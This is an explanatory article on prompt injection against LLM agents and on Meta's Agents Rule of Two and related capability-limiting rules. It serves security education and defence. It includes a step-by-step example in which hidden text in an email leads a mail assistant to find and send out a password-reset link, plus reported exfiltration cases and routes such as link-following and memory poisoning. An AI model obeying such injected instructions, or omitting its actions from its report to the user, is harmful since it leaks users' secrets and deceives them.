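# Prompt injection in AI agents and the rule of removing one capability: read, process or write

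## How text that an agent reads can take control of it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as a chatbot or a mail assistant. The attacker places text where the software will pick it up. The model receives this text alongside the developer's and user's instructions, and follows it as if it were one of them. A plain chatbot usually does no more damage than giving a wrong or embarrassing answer, but an *agent*, a language model that can also operate other software, can forward a password or send a payment to a stranger.

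Prompt injection was named in 2022, and nobody has yet found a dependable way to make models immune to it. Much of the practical advice is therefore about limiting the harm a successful injection could do through the agent built around the model. One well-known example, Meta's Agents Rule of Two (October 2025), allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three capabilities in one session: taking in untrusted content, reaching sensitive data or systems, and acting on the outside world. How much such a rule can achieve depends on how injections work, and they exploit the ordinary way agents handle text.

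### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes which token is likely to come next. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again. To make the model answer questions and carry out requests, developers train it further on example conversations. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) describes how these examples give each message a role (system, user or assistant) and teach the model to rank the developer's system messages above the user's.

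A model of this kind still produces only text. A *tool* connects it to other software. The developer lists each tool's name, its purpose and the details it needs in the model's input. When the model's output contains a call in the agreed format, a surrounding program intercepts it, runs the matching function, such as a calendar lookup, and adds the result to the model's input. The model then runs again. The result is ordinary input text, and nothing sets it apart from the text before it.

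The *context* is all the text the model is given at one moment. Evertz and colleagues write it as a growing list. At the start it is $\tau_0 = (x^{sys}, x^{usr})$, the developer's instructions and the user's request. After $n$ steps it is $\tau_n = (x^{sys}, x^{usr}, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where each $a_i$ is either text from the model or a tool call with its result. In their account, the attacker cannot change the model or $x^{sys}$, and can only plant text in data that one of the tools accesses. The attacker then has to wait until a tool call returns that text as part of some $a_i$.

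An agent is a model that runs in this loop. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by five traits: it gets a high-level goal from a person, breaks the goal into sub-tasks, acts through tools or other agents, revises its plan based on the results, and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The paper adds that people check on an agent much less often than it acts. This matters for security because an agent can complete a whole chain of actions before anyone looks.

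An office worker might connect a mail assistant to her account and give it tools to search the inbox, read a message, read the calendar, fetch a web page and send mail. If she asks whether she is free when a supplier wants to visit, the model outputs a call to search for the supplier's message, then a call to read it, then a call to read the calendar, and finally a reply. She doesn't choose any of these steps. The supplier's message partly determines them, because it contains the date to look up.

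### One sequence of tokens

A template joins the messages in an agent's context, which a developer sees as a list, into one continuous sequence for the model. A few special marker tokens in the sequence show where each message starts and what role it has. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that only these markers distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's request or the text of an email. The network has no separate input for instructions, so a sentence from a stranger's email passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, as the developer's rules.

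The markers do have an effect. Chatbot makers reserve characters for them that users cannot type, as the newspaper Mint explains, and training gives higher priority to text marked as the developer's. But a marker influences the output in the same way as any other token, by making some continuations more likely and others less likely. An operating system, by contrast, can block a program from accessing another program's memory no matter what text the program contains. Simon Willison, a software developer who has followed the problem from its beginnings, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything in the context is "glued together" into one sequence, and concludes that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Even the style of a passage seems to matter. In a study that Willison quotes, rewording the attack text to look less like the format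 a role normally has cut the average success rate of attacks from 61% to 10%.

Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. If the office worker tells her assistant to do whatever her manager asks for in his latest email, the assistant should follow the instructions in that email. Hofer and colleagues therefore describe the weakness as one of judgement in context, in which models often fail to tell a benign instruction in the data from a malicious one.

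### One attack on the mail assistant

Suppose that the office worker asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail and warn her about anything that clashes with her calendar. One of the three unread messages comes from a stranger and looks like an enquiry about a delivery. Below the enquiry, the stranger has added a paragraph in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to send the newest password-reset message in the inbox to an outside address. The table shows how the context grows.

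| Step | Output of the model | New text in the context | Author of the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | rules for the assistant, descriptions of the five tools, the request | developer and user |
| 1 | search the inbox for unread mail | three senders and subject lines | the three senders |
| 2 | read the first message | a note about a meeting at a new time | a colleague |
| 3 | read the second message | the delivery enquiry and the hidden paragraph | the attacker |
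| 4 | search the inbox for password resets | a list of private messages | companies the user deals with |
| 5 | read the newest of them | a working reset link | one of those companies |
| 6 | send mail to the outside address, with the link in it | a notice that the mail has gone out | the mail software |
| 7 | read the third message | a newsletter | its publisher |
| 8 | read the calendar | the day's appointments | the user |

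After step 3, no harm has been done. The attacker's paragraph is in the context, and if the model treats it as material for the summary, the worst result is an odd line in that summary. The attack succeeds or fails with the model's next output. The user's request makes the model likely to read the third message, but the hidden paragraph makes it likely to search for password resets instead. A single computation over the whole sequence determines which action the model outputs.

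In step 4, the outsider's text becomes an action. The surrounding program receives a well-formed call to a tool that the assistant is allowed to use, in the same format as the search in step 1. The call doesn't record which sentence in the context prompted it, so the program runs it. Step 5 then adds a secret that was not in the context when the attack began. The attacker did not have to know what the message contained, only that an inbox was likely to hold one like it. Step 6 sends the link outside, and no later correction can bring it back. The assistant then finishes its job and gives the user an accurate summary of her mail, which may well omit what it did for the attacker.

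The attacker in this story did not break a password or exploit a bug in the mail software. Stolen data can also leave without email, in the address of a web page that the assistant requests. An assistant that both reads and sends mail can also pass the attack on. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an injected paragraph could direct such an assistant to send copies of the paragraph to other people, whose own assistants would read it in turn, spreading it like a computer worm.

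Evertz and colleagues tested nearly the same route on real software. They gave two models from 2024, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, access to Google Mail and Google Drive. A file in the Drive held a four-digit password, and the developer had instructed the agent to keep passwords secret. The user asked for a summary of an email, which contained instructions to find the file and mail its contents to the attacker. The attack worked in 99% of 200 attempts, 100 with each model. The two failures came from botched tool calls, not from a model following the developer's instruction. The success rate is high partly because the models are old. In a different set-up, Hofer and colleagues got GPT-5 to carry out the attacker's action in about 5% of attempts, which is still a usable rate for someone who can send a thousand emails.

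### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions to the model. In September 2022 a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used the language model GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to any mention of remote work, and Twitter users soon got it to threaten the president. Such attacks mostly harm the developer, whose product misbehaves in public or reveals its hidden instructions.

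In an *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system. He writes text that the agent later reads in the course of its work, and the victim is usually the user, who has done nothing unusual. The attack on the mail assistant is an example. Greshake and colleagues, who introduced the term, list several ways to deliver the text. The attacker can leave it on a web page or in a code repository for a search to retrieve, or he can email it to the victim. He can also get the victim to copy it from a website and paste it into their own message to the agent. To keep the visible part small, he can use a short injection that only directs the model to fetch a longer one from somewhere else.

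*Jailbreaking*, unlike prompt injection, aims to get past the model's safety training so that it produces content its maker taught it to refuse, such as directions for making a drug. The attacker is typically the user. People confuse the two terms often enough that Willison (2024) wrote a post to insist that they mean different things. Most injected requests are unobjectionable in themselves. The mail assistant forwards messages every day, and its user may well ask it for a reset link. Training a model to refuse dangerous subjects therefore does little against an injected request to forward a message. The request is wrong because of who made it, and the model has no reliable record of that.

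### The comparison with SQL injection

Several people noticed the problem in 2022. The security company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), published that September. On 13 May a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 might be open to the equivalent of SQL injection and used the phrase "prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term. The name caught on through Willison's post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The day before he wrote it, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside had shown that a sentence inside a text for translation could cancel the instruction to translate it, even when the prompt warned the model that such a sentence might come.

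All of these attacks came from the person typing. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues showed that someone outside the conversation could also carry out an attack. For example, invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open beside it. The researchers also described the danger of assistants that read email, access personal data and send mail, before such assistants were common.

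Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send questions and commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds an SQL command by pasting a visitor's entry between quotation marks, for example in a command to find the user with that name. If the entry contains a quotation mark, the database treats that mark as the end of the name and the rest of the entry as part of the command. In Willison's example, the added text deletes the whole table of users.

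Programmers can prevent this completely with a *parameterised query*. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and sends the visitor's entry separately. The database then treats the entry as a value and never as a command, whatever characters it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped for language models that worked the same way, with one field for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had two such fields, but injections placed in the data field still worked. Goodside tried wrapping the untrusted text in quotation marks, as a database driver would, but another programmer soon found a way round it. By April 2023 Willison thought that "parameterized prompts" were extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build on the models of the time.

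The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that security professionals who know SQL injection tend to assume prompt injection is similar and can be fixed in a similar way. He grants that the two look similar. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, data has become an instruction, just as in SQL injection. But a database engine treats data and instructions as different things, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking the data, training the model to prefer instructions and filtering for suspicious phrases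 all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

David C sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly fixed the way SQL injection was. He is right to be cautious, because his argument rests on how present models work and may not hold for models with a different design. So far, no other design has solved the problem. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security foundation OWASP, still called it unsolved at the level of architecture, also because models process their input as a single sequence of tokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. Fogel works for a company that sells AI security and so has some interest in the claim, but academic researchers describe the mechanism the same way. David C worries more about repeating the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend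 on databases. It took about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare. Companies are now following much the same order, building language models into most of their applications before prompt injection has a fix.

### The confused deputy

David C proposes an older idea, the *confused deputy*, as the better guide. A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for him. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's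 billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging notes. He had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the notes overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could find no faulty line of code in the compiler. The part that wrote debugging notes was correct when its programmers wrote it, and it "became wrong" when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. Agents go wrong in the same way. A mail assistant that can only read messages and answer its user can't send a reset link to a stranger, even if it follows the instructions in the hidden paragraph. Once the assistant also has a tool that sends mail, reading a message becomes dangerous, although the assistant reads it the same way as before.

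Hardy argued that the compiler drew its authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed replacing file names with keys that each identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The customer would pass the compiler a key for his own output file, but he could not direct it to the billing records because he had no key for them. The mail assistant is in the same position as the original compiler. It acts with the user's full rights over her account, and the text that steers it comes partly from her and partly from whoever has written to her.

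However, Hardy's remedy does not fully carry over to language models. The compiler's code used the customer's file name in one place and its own in another, so a programmer could attach the right key to each. In a language model, every output depends on the whole context, so the code has no separate places to attach the keys. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers should assume an injection will sometimes succeed, and should judge the potential harm by the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools. They should enforce limits on those tools in ordinary software outside the model, where no wording can change them. If the remaining risk is still too great, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

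He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger may write to the office worker but may not search her inbox, read her messages, look at her calendar or send mail in her name. Under this rule, the assistant would lose four of its five tools as soon as it opened the stranger's message at step 3. The search for password resets would then fail, but the call to read the third message, which the user had asked for, would fail too.

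## The rule that an agent should hold at most two of three capabilities

If a mail assistant's privileges fell to a stranger's level whenever it opened a stranger's message, it could do very little for its user. A less restrictive approach lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination and lets the developer choose which one to remove. Security engineers have drawn up several such lists. They look alike but guard against different harms, and the case for removing just one capability is stronger for preventing data theft than for preventing damage to systems.

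### Three lists of three

The oldest list, which dates from 2019 according to Willison (2025), is for ordinary browser code and comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. *The Rule Of 2*, in *Chromium Docs*, tells programmers to pick no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. An unsafe language, such as C or C++, does not stop a program from writing to the wrong part of memory, so an attacker can craft an image file that takes over the program decoding it. If that program has high privilege, the attacker can then do whatever the user can do. As of March 2019, memory corruption was the obvious cause of about 125 of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs.

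A programmer who has to decode images from the internet can write the decoder in a memory-safe language such as Rust, run it in a *sandbox* (a process without most of the usual privileges), or accept only files with cryptographic proof that they come from a trusted source. The Chrome security team generally rejects new features that process untrusted input in a memory-unsafe language without a sandbox, although some older Chromium code still does this.

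In June 2025, Willison gave the name *lethal trifecta* to an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker. Besides email and web requests, external communication includes loading an image or showing the user a link to click, since either can carry stolen data out. The trifecta covers only theft. A stranger's email could also get an agent to delete a customer database, which doesn't require the agent to communicate externally.

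Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, draws on both earlier lists. Until researchers find a way for models to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

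Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a database record or a hotel booking. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, liked that the rule added state changes, because the trifecta had covered only theft.

| List | Way in for the attacker | What is at stake | Third condition | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | untrustworthy inputs | high privilege | unsafe language | takeover through memory bugs |
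| Willison | untrusted content | private data | external communication | data theft |
| Meta | untrustworthy inputs | sensitive systems or private data | changing state or communicating externally | data theft, unwanted actions, disruption |

Meta's rule also differs in that it applies to each session, meaning one run of the agent with one continuous context. An agent that needs all three capabilities within one session may have them, but it may not work autonomously. A person has to approve what it does, or the developer needs "another reliable means of validation".

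The third condition in Chromium's list, the choice of programming language, differs from the others because it determines how a program is built, not what it does. A decoder rewritten in Rust decodes the same images as before, so Chromium's engineers can sometimes follow their rule without losing any features. Agent developers have no equivalent option, because the unsafe part is the model and no vendor sells a safe one. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tell programmers to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output. An agent developer who follows Meta's rule therefore always has to give up something the agent could have done.

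Other sources define the three conditions differently. Microsoft also uses the phrase "lethal trifecta", but *ASTELD* (2026) reports its third condition as the ability to communicate with *and act upon* external services, which is close to Meta's. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) also counts writing to the agent's own long-term memory as an external action. TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* lists other possible conditions, including unpredictable running costs and the ability to pursue long-term goals without checking with a person. Some of these have little to do with prompt injection. A developer who hears that a product "avoids the lethal trifecta" therefore has to ask which three conditions are meant.

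### The chain from entry to effect

Meta argues for stopping at two because it sees an attack as a chain, A → B → C. Malicious text has to enter the agent's context, the agent has to reach something of value, and the result has to take effect outside. In the attack on the office worker's mail assistant, the hidden paragraph entered the context at step 3, and the agent read the reset link at step 5 and sent it out at step 6. The attacker would have got nothing if any of these steps had been impossible.

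In a similar example from Meta, a spam message tells an assistant called Email-Bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them. Removing A limits Email-Bot to processing mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never enters the context. Removing B means running Email-Bot in a test environment with no real mail, where the attack works but obtains nothing. Removing C means Email-Bot can send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

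The steps of the attack don't have to follow the order A, B, C. If the agent has already read the reset link when it opens the stranger's message, the attacker needs only the last step. The risk arises whenever untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out are present together. This is why Meta allows an agent to begin by browsing the web with A and C, then lose its ability to communicate and gain access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the context, so restoring communication would bring all three together.

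A little arithmetic shows why cutting a link differs from weakening it. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a malicious message reaches the context, $p_B$ the probability that the agent then obtains private data because of it, and $p_C$ the probability that the agent then sends the data to the attacker. The probability of theft for one message is

$$p = p_A \times p_B \times p_C.$$

A filter or better training lowers one of these factors. Suppose these defences reduce $p$ to one in a thousand. An attacker who sends a thousand messages still has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the assistant cannot send the attacker anything, $p_C$ is zero, so the attacker's chance of success is also zero, however many messages he sends.

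Vendors have already blocked attacks by restricting one capability. Willison lists more than a dozen products from which researchers extracted data by prompt injection between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data left by, which did not require the model to get better at recognising attacks.

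### What "deterministically reduced" means

Meta says that following the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks. Severity here means the worst that can happen. An Email-Bot that can write only to trusted recipients may fall for injections as often as before, but it can't forward the inbox to a stranger when it does. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* explains "deterministically" as meaning predictable, rule-based and binary. A list of permitted recipients, for example, always gives the same result for the same address. A classifier that scans messages for injected instructions, which Chrome (2026) also recommends to developers, only estimates whether a message contains them, so an attacker can keep rewording his message until the classifier gets it wrong.

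The guarantee holds only if ordinary software outside the model enforces the limit, as David C advises, rather than a line in the system prompt. The software must also block every route to the removed capability. Willison describes a case from July 2026 involving the Claude chatbot, which could recall a user's earlier chats and fetch web pages. Its maker, Anthropic, had restricted the fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so an injected instruction to put private data into a new web address failed every time. But the rules also let the tool follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic closed the gap.

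The rule also requires someone to label the data correctly. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of notes on Meta's post of the same title, a security researcher asks how Email-Bot's developer is supposed to tell spam, which is untrusted, from private mail, which is sensitive, when both arrive in the same inbox. A letter from a real customer is likely to be both untrusted and sensitive.

The same researcher wonders whether C includes changes to the agent's internal state, such as notes it keeps for later. The answer matters because Meta counts capabilities per session. An attacker can get an agent to write his instruction into its memory file, then wait for a later session in which the agent trusts its own notes and has access to private data. The attack can succeed even if each session holds only two capabilities. *ASTELD* describes this route for OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its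 memory in ordinary text files. The guarantee therefore requires that a new session carry nothing over from earlier ones, or that the developer treat saved notes as untrusted input.

Finally, the chain starts with an outsider's text, so the argument doesn't cover a model that goes wrong without such text. In a November 2025 discussion of Meta's rule on the forum Hacker News, reproduced on the site frontpage, a programmer called wunderwuzzi23 pointed out that a model can contain a backdoor from its training data or make things up. An agent with B and C and no untrusted input could still wipe a server by mistake. Meta excludes agent mistakes from the rule's scope.

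### Theft and damage

Data theft can be divided into the three capabilities because the attacker has to get the data out. An agent that reads a password does no harm until it sends the password somewhere, and the developer can let the agent read data but block it from sending any.

Causing damage, by contrast, takes only two steps: the agent reads the malicious text and carries out the harmful act. Suppose an agent has access to *production*, the live systems that a company runs on, and an injected instruction tells it to delete a file there. The file belongs to a sensitive system (B) and deleting it changes state (C), so a single tool call involves both.

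Some researchers therefore divide the problem into two parts. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses *source-sink analysis*, an older method from software security. A source is any way an attacker can influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party or using a tool. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an injection that does real harm must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or let untrusted content trigger a capability that the agent was not supposed to have. Only the first kind of harm requires private data.

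Meta's rule can still prevent damage, but it gives the developer less choice. If the agent must read untrusted text, the developer can let it read production data but change nothing, which removes C, or let it change anything in a test copy, which removes B. Either way, the agent can't write to production. gs17, a commenter in the Hacker News thread on frontpage, similarly observed that the real choice seems to be between untrustworthy inputs and sensitive systems.

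The wording of B hides some of this difficulty. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta and one of the post's writers, explained in the thread that B includes access to any sensitive system. He said an agent without B may write and communicate freely, but not with systems that matter to its user's security. Under that definition, an agent with only A and C can't do serious damage, because access to anything it could seriously damage would count as B. This makes the rule true almost by definition, but the developer still has to work out which systems matter, which is much harder than checking whether an agent has a tool for sending mail.

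An agent can also do damage through its user. For example, a stranger's message could lead the mail assistant to report in its summary that a supplier has new bank details. The assistant has no payment tool, so the office worker makes the payment herself. In Meta's terms, the agent had only A and B, and a person took the outward action. Meta places misinformation in an agent's answer among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection. That seems right for a wrong date in a summary, but a large payment to the wrong account could easily cost more than a leaked email.

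### "Read, process, write"

Some programmers rejected the rule altogether in the Hacker News thread *New prompt injection papers* (item 45794245). bawolff likened it to a weak form of air-gapping, which means keeping a computer off every network, and found it as unsatisfying as securing a laptop by never turning it on. imtringued replied that the rule was nonsense and that its author had described "the standard 'read, process, write' flow of computation" and decided that removing one of the three made everything safe.

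If this is right, Meta has identified nothing specific to prompt injection. Every useful program takes something in, works on it and puts something out, and a program that can't do one of these is safe only because it is useless. Imtringued instead wanted developers to separate the system prompt mechanically from untrusted data. The comment's models for this are SQL's named parameter (the placeholder in a parameterised query) and the *content security policy*, a list from a website that tells the browser which sources may supply scripts. The policy guards against *cross-site scripting*, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other people open.

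Imtringued did not say which step of computation corresponds to which capability. The natural match is reading with A, processing with B and writing with C, but it is loose. An agent reads private data, so A and B both concern reading. A depends on who could have written the data, and B on who would suffer if it leaked. Processing has no counterpart in Meta's list. A model processes whatever is in its context, and a developer cannot remove that ability and still have an agent.

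Meta's examples show the error in the objection more directly, because the agent in each one still reads, processes and writes after the developer has removed a capability.

| Agent in Meta's examples | Capability removed | What the agent loses | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding agent | A | material from unvetted authors | read vetted material, work on production systems |
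| Web research assistant | B | the user's logged-in accounts and most private information | read the web, fill in forms, send requests |
| Travel assistant | C | unconfirmed bookings, web addresses it makes up itself | search, use the customer's details, book after confirmation |

The developer removes reading only where the text is untrusted, access only where the data or system is sensitive, and action only where it has consequences that nobody has checked. Restrictions of this kind are normal in computer security. Operating systems have long restricted which programs may read or write which files, even though reading and writing files is ordinary computation.

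The objection is stronger when developers apply the rule strictly, because the words "untrusted" and "sensitive" cover a great deal in a real business. In the copy of the thread on frontpage, a participant called wj asked whether a company could trust the data in its own customer database. Willison answered that anything an attacker might be able to fill in is untrusted. But wj replied that this makes any customer database that has ever stored an email untrusted, although businesses usually trust it more than any other source. Another participant, ares623, thought that language models need all three capabilities to provide much of their value to the general public. A developer who labels everything cautiously may end up with an agent as limited as the one imtringued described, while looser labels make the agent more useful but give less protection.

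The difference David C describes between databases and language models is a problem for the proposed remedy. He writes that developers can prevent cross-site scripting, like SQL injection, because the software already processes data and instructions differently. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* adds that a model's input contains no unforgeable record of where any part of it came from. Even a perfect separation of data and instructions would not suit tasks that require an agent to follow instructions found in data, such as a manager's email.

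Still, people who compare agents to operating systems support imtringued's view. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) classes indirect prompt injection as *control-flow hijacking*, in which an attacker's input decides what a program does next, and argues that a protected system never gives outside data that power. It says agents need protections that operating systems already have, not a new theory. This view is compatible with David C's argument if the separation happens in the software around the model. Willison said much the same in his reply to imtringued, where he called separation "difficult but not impossible" and pointed to CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that tracks data in ordinary code outside the model. Imtringued is therefore right that separation would be a better foundation, but it takes a good deal of engineering, whereas a developer can remove a tool in an afternoon.

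### The rule as a minimum bar

Critics fairly objected that Meta's original diagram labeled every pair of capabilities "safe". Willison argued that an agent with A and C can still do harm, and he records that Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". In the thread on frontpage, Ayzenberg called the criticism of the label "100% valid". He wrote that the rule does not describe a sufficient level of security, but is "a minimum bar" that developers need in order to prevent the worst effects of prompt injection deterministically.

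The chain argument supports a different claim, that removing one capability is *enough* to stop data theft if the removal is complete. Treating the rule as a minimum bar means that removing one is *necessary*, so an unsupervised agent with all three is unacceptable. Necessity is harder to establish, because someone might find a safe way to combine all three. A participant called jFriedensreich proposed *taint tracking*, in which software labels data by its source and carries the label along. If an agent writes a file under the influence of untrusted text, the file becomes untrusted too, and the software can then refuse risky uses of it. jFriedensreich considers the trifecta combined with taint tracking more general and more practical than Meta's rule. Meta's exception for reliable validation can accommodate such a system, but it makes the rule less definite because Meta doesn't say how reliable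 the validation must be. Willison answered that he saw Meta's rule as a step forward "purely as a communication tool".

Simple rules are easy to communicate, which worried another participant, ArcHound. In ArcHound's experience, one sentence that managers like to hear can derail a company's whole approach to security, especially if it saves money. Meta warns in its post that following the rule is not enough on its own, that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that developers still need *least privilege*, the older principle of giving each program only the access its job requires. For example, a mail assistant with A and B may satisfy Meta's rule and still have access to ten years of mail when its user only asked about today's.

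Meta also meant the rule to last only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against its newest models in the coding agent Claude Code with an additional safeguard called auto mode switched on. Anthropic had commissioned an outside company to run the test. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from following a project's instructions to install a malicious software package. The newest models are much harder to take over than those of 2025, but they do not yet meet Meta's condition for retiring the rule.

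## Listing what an agent reads, what it can reach and what it can change

To apply Meta's rule, a developer first has to find out which of the three capabilities an agent already has. This means listing everything that can put text into the agent's context or act on the model's output. It is easy to get this wrong because people tend to judge each tool separately and by its name.

### Three questions for every tool

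The developer lists every tool and every other source of text, such as uploaded files or notes stored from earlier sessions, and asks three questions about each:

- **Who could have written what it returns?** If an outsider could have, it gets an A.
- **What does it expose?** If it gives access to private data, or to a system whose misuse would matter, it gets a B.
- **Who could observe or suffer its effects?** If it sends anything out or changes anything outside the conversation, it gets a C.

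The mail assistant's five tools come out as follows.

| Tool | Who could have written what it returns | What it exposes | Who could observe or suffer its effects | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox | anyone who has emailed the user, since senders write the subject lines | senders and subjects of private mail | nobody | A, B |
| Read a message | the sender | the full text, including reset links | nobody | A, B |
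| Read the calendar | anyone who can send the user an invitation | her appointments and whom she meets | nobody | A, B |
| Fetch a web page | the page's author | nothing private, if it opens only public pages | the site's owner, who sees the requested address | A, C |
| Send mail | the mail software, which returns a notice | nothing new | the recipient, and the user, whose name is on the message | C |

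None of these five ordinary office tools has all three marks, but the assistant as a whole does. The easiest marks to miss are the calendar's A and the web tool's C. Outsiders can put text in the owner's own calendar by inviting her to events and writing the descriptions. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains a standard for connecting tools, mentions an attack that researchers hid in the description of a Google Calendar event. The web tool can send data as well as read pages, because the addresses it requests can carry stolen text. The assistant would therefore still have C without the send-mail tool.

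Some marks depend on how the developer set up the tool. For example, the web tool also needs a B if it can open pages on the company's internal network or uses the office worker's logins. The agent may later lose a useful function because of an unnecessary mark, but a missing mark hides a way to attack it.

### Sources and sinks

OpenAI's source-sink analysis turns the table into a list of possible attacks, with the tools marked A as sources and those marked C as sinks. To steal data, an attacker needs a route from a source, through a tool marked B, to a sink. The mail assistant has four sources, three tools that expose private data and two sinks, so there are $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ routes. Some routes use one tool twice, as in the theft of the reset link, where the assistant read both the stranger's message and the private one with the same tool. Removing the send-mail tool would still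 leave 12 routes, all ending in a web request.

OpenAI describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that used such a route. An email disguised as a follow-up about restructuring contained instructions for the assistant to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and submit them to a "compliance validation system" at a public web address. The attack worked in half of the tests where the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's mail about a new employee process. The source was the email and the sink was a web request, so the attacker did not need a tool that sends mail.

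UT Austin's teaching slides, *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, include an exercise in which students fill in four boxes for an agent: untrusted source, protected asset, dangerous sink and plausible failure. The last box is useful because the developer has to name a specific harm, which may not be theft. In one example from the slides, an emailed delivery notice contains hidden text instructing an agent to delete as many files as it can. The source is the email, and the sink is the *shell*, a program that runs typed commands. This kind of damage requires no private data, so the developer also has to look for direct routes from any source to any sink that can alter something valuable.

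### Why the marks belong to the whole session

All of an agent's tools share one context, so a sentence from a web page can determine who receives an email several steps later, even though the web tool and the mail tool share no code. The Model Context Protocol project likewise says that whether an email search tool is safe depends on what other tools the agent has.

The developer therefore has to list every tool the agent could call before its context is cleared, including tools the user's request does not need. Even if the office worker only asks whether she is free on Thursday, her assistant can still send mail.

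The security company Snyk labels tools similarly, as "untrusted content", "private data" and "public sink" tools. It describes an attack on a programming assistant that could read tickets from Jira, a task-tracking system. Anyone could submit a ticket, so the ticket reader was a source of untrusted content. A separate tool read files on the user's computer, which might include passwords, and another could send web requests. Invariant Labs, Snyk's research division, has since released a preview of software that automatically searches for such combinations of tools.

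### How connectors change the count

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting tools to applications built on language models. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Parasites in the Toolchain*. The application, called the *host*, connects to one or more *servers*. Each server is a small program that offers a group of tools, such as tools for handling files or a mail account, and supplies the descriptions of those tools. The host passes the descriptions to the model and forwards each of the model's calls to the right server.

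With such a standard, users can add tools that the agent's developer never considered. Suppose the mail assistant came with only the first three tools in the table. It would have only A and B, so it would satisfy Meta's rule. The office worker then adds a connector that fetches web pages, so that the assistant can look up suppliers' opening hours. The connector cannot access her mail on its own, but the assistant can, and it can now use the connector to send the contents out. The mail tools have not changed, so she has no obvious reason to check them again.

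Software makers give her little help with this. Willison points out that a vendor can fix a leak in its own product but cannot protect users who combine tools themselves. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, most MCP applications treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) adds that users of agents such as OpenClaw install other people's components themselves, often without central review.

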